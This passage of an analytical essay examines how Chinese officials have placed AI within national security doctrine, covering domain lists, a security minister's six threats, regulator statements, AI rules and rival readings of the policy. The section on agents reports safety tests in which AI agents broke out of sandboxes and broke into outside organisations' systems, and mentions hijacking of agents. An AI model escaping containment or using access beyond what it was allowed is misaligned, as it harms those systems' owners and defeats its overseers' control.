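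Low-altitude airspace has not clearly become a twenty-first domain either. An official article for National Security Education Day on 15 April 2026, published almost six months after the recommendations, still refers to twenty key domains and gives AI, gene technology and 6G networks as examples of emerging fields. The standard count therefore did not yet match the longer list. The Party committee of a science school at the Beijing Institute of Technology reprinted the article in *2026年5月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2026) for members to study.

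### AI's closest companions

The table compares the main lists, covering only the seven fields at issue. A dash means that the passage does not mention a field, not that officials had excluded it from national security.

| Text and passage | Networks | Data | AI | Biology | Space | Deep sea | Poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education outline, new domains, 2020 | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
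| Politburo readout, November 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Party Congress report, October 2022 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | "The sea" | – |
| Commission meeting, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Third Plenum, public safety, July 2024 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Xi on public safety, February 2025 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| White paper, twenty domains, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
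| White paper, non-traditional threats | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White paper, new technologies | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| White paper, emerging fields at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| White paper, emerging fields abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan recommendations, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nine of these passages mention AI. Eight of those also mention networks, six mention data, six mention biology, and three mention space, the deep sea and the poles. Two of those three name all seven fields, and the third is about diplomacy. Four of the nine passages come from the white paper, so the exact counts matter less than the pattern.

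AI is most closely linked to networks and data because companies train AI systems on data and deliver them over networks, so a single online service may raise questions about all three. Biology is less closely linked. Like AI, it involves useful research that can cause harm, but officials sometimes deal with it separately, along with public health or food and drugs.

Whether AI was treated as a frontier like the seabed or as a digital risk depended at least as much on who was writing as on when. The dates only partly support a shift from the first view to the second. The education outline's line on military competition put AI with space and networks in 2020, and the think-tank researchers put it with space, the deep sea and the poles in 2021. But the Politburo was already grouping it with biosecurity, networks and data in November 2021. Soldiers and strategists were concerned with competition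 between states, while the leaders' security readouts set tasks for officials who had to manage risks at home. In October 2025 the Central Committee put both groups in one list, but it kept AI next to networks and data.

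## What the classification means for AI governance

By the end of 2025, official lists of security domains regularly included AI. In 2026, ministers and regulators described their fears about AI in more detail, and those fears differed. Most of the rules that bind AI companies in China came from the internet regulator, which began drafting them before the Politburo first named AI security in November 2021.

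### Chen Yixin's article

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote the most detailed warning from a security official. His article appeared on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace (中国网信), the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Caixin, a Chinese business news service, gives the title as 《全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展》, which calls for both a security barrier and the healthy, orderly development of AI.

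Chen begins with rivalry between states, calling AI the "main arena of global technological competition" (Cowhig's English translation, 2026) and saying that the great powers now also compete over it strategically. He then summarises Xi's guidance in eight points. The first is to treat AI as a strategic industry. The second is that innovation is the main driving force and security the baseline requirement. The third is that AI should improve people's lives, for example in education and health care. Chen explains what the country can gain from AI before turning to the dangers.

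He names six threats, which the finance portal 金融界 published in Chinese:

1. **Politics.** Hostile forces can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk, which threatens political, institutional and ideological security. Chen adds that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026.
2. **Network attacks.** Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it faster to find software flaws and write malware. Some states and organisations can now chain attacks together automatically, which endangers critical infrastructure.
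3. **Spying and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect and sift data, while Chinese users paste sensitive material into foreign AI products. Open-source agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer, can leak data or let an outsider take control of the device.
4. **Technological monopoly.** Countries with a lead in AI cite national security to restrict exports, dominate standards and keep their systems closed.
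5. **Social order.** Opaque algorithms and corrupted data can worsen bias, automated decisions blur responsibility, and the law lags behind.
6. **War.** AI is becoming central to intelligence, targeting and command, and Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Most of these threats come from a human adversary, usually a foreign one. The exception is social order, where the harm can come from a faulty system or a careless company. None of the six headings concerns an AI system that escapes its operators' control. The threat of monopoly also differs from the others because the danger is that China will have too little advanced AI.

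Chen proposes a system for preventing and controlling AI risks. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants closer coordination between government departments, stronger security reviews, and a supervision platform that would monitor risks and give early warning. He also wants specific laws on the research, development, application and oversight of AI. His call for more research into AI's basic principles, chips and software is industrial policy as much as risk control.

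Foreign commentary focused on the political risks. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard, said that Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry, and that he did not mention calls by Anthropic and OpenAI around the same time to slow the development of the most advanced models. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French review Le Grand Continent, concluded that the Party worries most about its hold on the political process. That is a fair account of Chen's priorities, but his ministry is responsible for catching spies and subversives, so the rest of the government may not rank the threats the same way.

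### Agents acting without oversight

Twelve days earlier, on 1 September, the CAC had presented a different list. Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five AI risks at a press conference, according to 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The first was technical weakness, meaning that models are hard to interpret and a tiny change to an input can produce a wrong answer. The second was leaps in capability and the risk of "extreme loss of control" (极端失控). The other three were insecure agents, misuse, and "technological hegemony", meaning foreign export controls and the spread of foreign values through training data. Wang included harmful online content, which is close to Chen's first threat, under misuse, the fourth risk.

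As evidence for loss of control, Wang cited recent safety tests in which agents built on advanced models had broken out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and attacked real systems outside. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) recounts two such disclosures. OpenAI said its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had also entered other organisations' systems. Wang described a wider shift from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks. An attacker who hijacks an agent with full access to a computer can use it to steal data or reach the rest of the network.

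These incidents changed the focus of Chinese policymakers, who had concentrated on immediate harms such as deepfakes and risks to children, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology hedge fund, told the agency that the cybersecurity effects of agents acting without human oversight "would rank very high" among the government's concerns. Brian Tse, head of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said that incidents, jumps in capability and the automation of AI development had all made the subject a higher priority. He also said that officials still see AI as similar to electricity or the car, useful and manageable through regulation.

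Neither man speaks for the government, but Wang's press conference supports what they say. The change was still one of degree, because Xi had already called for AI to be "controllable" in 2018 and insisted on human control in a speech on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure. The incidents gave officials concrete examples of a risk they had so far described in general terms. They were also easy for Chinese officials to discuss because they happened in American laboratories.

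Chinese scholars have been debating whether AI is mainly a tool of security or a source of threat. A theory article in People's Daily in June 2026 opens by calling AI a "key variable" that is redrawing the boundaries of national security, which fits both views. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, 2026) describes advanced AI as both a driver of development and a possible amplifier of risk. It focuses on terrorists and criminal gangs, who are not among the main adversaries Chen identifies. One essay examines whether China and the United States could limit that kind of misuse together. The collection grew out of talks with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Munich, which may explain why it focuses on an enemy both governments share.

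Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, comes closer to the engineers' worry in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a December article in the People's Daily. Zhang separates risks inside the technology and its use, such as false output and deepfakes, from "derived" risks to public safety and ethics, which come from malicious use or from a system going out of control. Zhang proposes controls throughout a model's life, from training to retirement. For high-risk systems, these include close monitoring, auditable records, and a human who can step in.

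### The agencies and their rules

The Central National Security Commission sets priorities, but other bodies do most of the visible work. The CAC, together with other ministries, has issued the main rules:

- rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022;
- rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, since January 2023;
- interim measures on generative AI, since August 2023.

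Under the 2023 measures, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise the public.

The police check compliance, and in December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau explained its inspections in a notice carried by Yicai, a financial news service. The bureau said that filing a model is an entry procedure and does not prove that the model is safe. A company that builds a public service on another firm's registered model must still complete its own registration and assessment. The bureau complained that many companies buy security equipment without using it or write rules that nobody follows, and warned that inspectors may treat such rules as evidence of poor management. It also told companies to detect and block high-risk requests and to keep records of where their data comes from.

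The legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law through amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It also encourages the use of AI to protect networks, so it treats AI as both a tool and a hazard. A Xinhua commentary of July 2026 describes the change as bringing AI into the country's system of cybersecurity law. That is accurate, though the article's commitments apply to the state, not to companies.

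China still has no comprehensive AI law. The justice minister, He Rong, promised in March 2026 to speed up research on legislation. In late July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, called for faster progress on an AI law, according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's innovation and high-technology department, said the government would accelerate a "basic, comprehensive" law. Caixin reported that other laws would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Wang also promised safety standards for an AI system's whole life.

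The content of the AI law has been in dispute for years. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun and colleagues, 2024), a forum in a Beihang University journal, discussed it after academics had published several rival drafts. According to the journal's editors, most scholars by then favoured legislation but disagreed about its aims, structure and detailed rules. The first contribution repeats the Party's formula that security and development should have equal weight.

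### Did the label come first?

The order of events suggests that the security label did not cause the first rules. The CAC published its draft on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, about three months before the Politburo named AI security. It published its draft on generative AI in April 2023, before the Central National Security Commission discussed AI at the end of May. In both cases the regulator was responding to services already in use or about to launch.

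The generative AI measures cite the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress as their legal basis, but not the National Security Law. Regulators extended a system built for websites and apps, with its filings, assessments and bans on certain content, to a new kind of product. They would probably have done so even if AI had never become a separate security domain.

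The label may have mattered more afterwards. It gave the Ministry of State Security a reason to set out its own programme for AI, and it may have made it easier for legislators to add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It has been less effective at producing new obligations. Five years after the Politburo's meeting, Chen was still asking for specific laws and a supervision platform, and the agency promising a comprehensive law was an economic planning body. Listing a domain seems to help officials claim a role in governing it, but the rules depend on which agency already has legal powers.

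### Three readings of the policy

On one reading, Chinese officials rank AI risks by the threat they pose to Party rule. The doctrine supports this directly. A section heading in the 2025 white paper calls for keeping political security in first place, and Chen puts political threats at the top of his list. The binding rules are the best evidence, however. The generative AI measures prohibit content that incites the subversion of state power, and the duty to undergo assessment depends on a service's influence over public opinion. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. They would therefore cover a modest public chatbot but not an agent that broke out of a company's internal test, as OpenAI's did, even though such an agent could do great damage.

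Others argue that the security framing also leaves room for accidents and loss of control. Wang Lihong's list is the best evidence for this, because it came from the agency that writes the rules and put technical failure and loss of control ahead of harmful content. Xi's demand for human control carries more authority but is less detailed. Even so, the proposals for monitoring agents and high-risk systems appear mostly in speeches and articles, and few have become binding on companies. A requirement for developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, which Wang Ruomeng mentioned in November, might become binding.

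A third view is that the goal of development outweighs both concerns. At the Politburo session of April 2025, Xi stressed self-reliance and practical applications, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). The government has backed this with money and targets. The NDRC reported that AI-related industries had grown by more than 30 per cent and that computing capacity for AI was 2.8 times its level a year earlier. It also cited an estimate that the national computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. By December 2026, AI had reached over 80 per cent of key industries, by the NDRC's count in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and more than 30 national bases were testing its uses. The count does not measure how much those industries depend on AI.

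Even the plans for new rules are meant to protect growth. Wang Ruomeng promised transition periods to ease the burden on companies, and regulatory sandboxes, where firms can try out new products under relaxed rules. Development and safety also overlap in practice, since the first uses the NDRC wants to promote include mining, work at height and disaster response, where machines could do dangerous work in place of people.

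Development's influence on AI policy is clearest in pace and spending, while the evidence for political security's influence is strongest in the rules on what companies may offer the public. In pursuing growth, officials have delayed a comprehensive AI law but kept the content rules. Concern about losing control of AI has become prominent in official statements, but so far it has had much less effect on what companies must do. An AI law that imposed duties on companies for models they never release to the public would be good evidence that this had changed.

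### Human control and overstretched security

Xi warned about AI and complained about other governments in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. His opening questions included how people should "get along with thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms help to make decisions, according to the official English text. He offered four proposals, on openness, security, cultural diversity and global governance. Under security, he said that AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others.

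The two demands fit together if security concerns justify controls on AI systems but not on trade in AI technology. That would suit China, which needs foreign chips and wants other countries to adopt its open models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP that China worries "security" may be used to restrict its technological development. He also thought China and the United States were reaching a shared understanding of the risks. When Xi met President Trump in September, the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to 凤凰网. These would be useful in an emergency but would not limit what a company can build.

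Critics can answer Xi's complaint by pointing out that China's own open-ended list of domains can make almost anything a security matter. The white paper says that China does not seek to overextend the concept of security or to achieve absolute security, which one state gains by making others less safe. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Xi objects to governments that use security to deny technology to other countries, while critics such as Blanchette object to how much of domestic policy the doctrine covers. A government could define security very broadly at home and still place few restrictions on foreigners.

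China's practice blurs the distinction. Its export controls on drones restrict other countries' access to technology, and Chen treats the use of foreign AI products as a channel for leaks. That concern may be justified, since data sent to a foreign company's servers is beyond China's control. But a government that accepts it has to explain why another country's fear of Chinese technology stretches the idea of security too far. Wang Lihong's list has the same problem. Alongside sandbox escapes and insecure agents, it includes falling demand for some kinds of labour and what Wang called false test reports about Chinese models. Because *anquan* also means "safety", job losses may belong on a list of AI's harms without being threats to the state. Unfavourable test results are harder to count as a security risk, since independent testing is one way to find out whether a model is under control.
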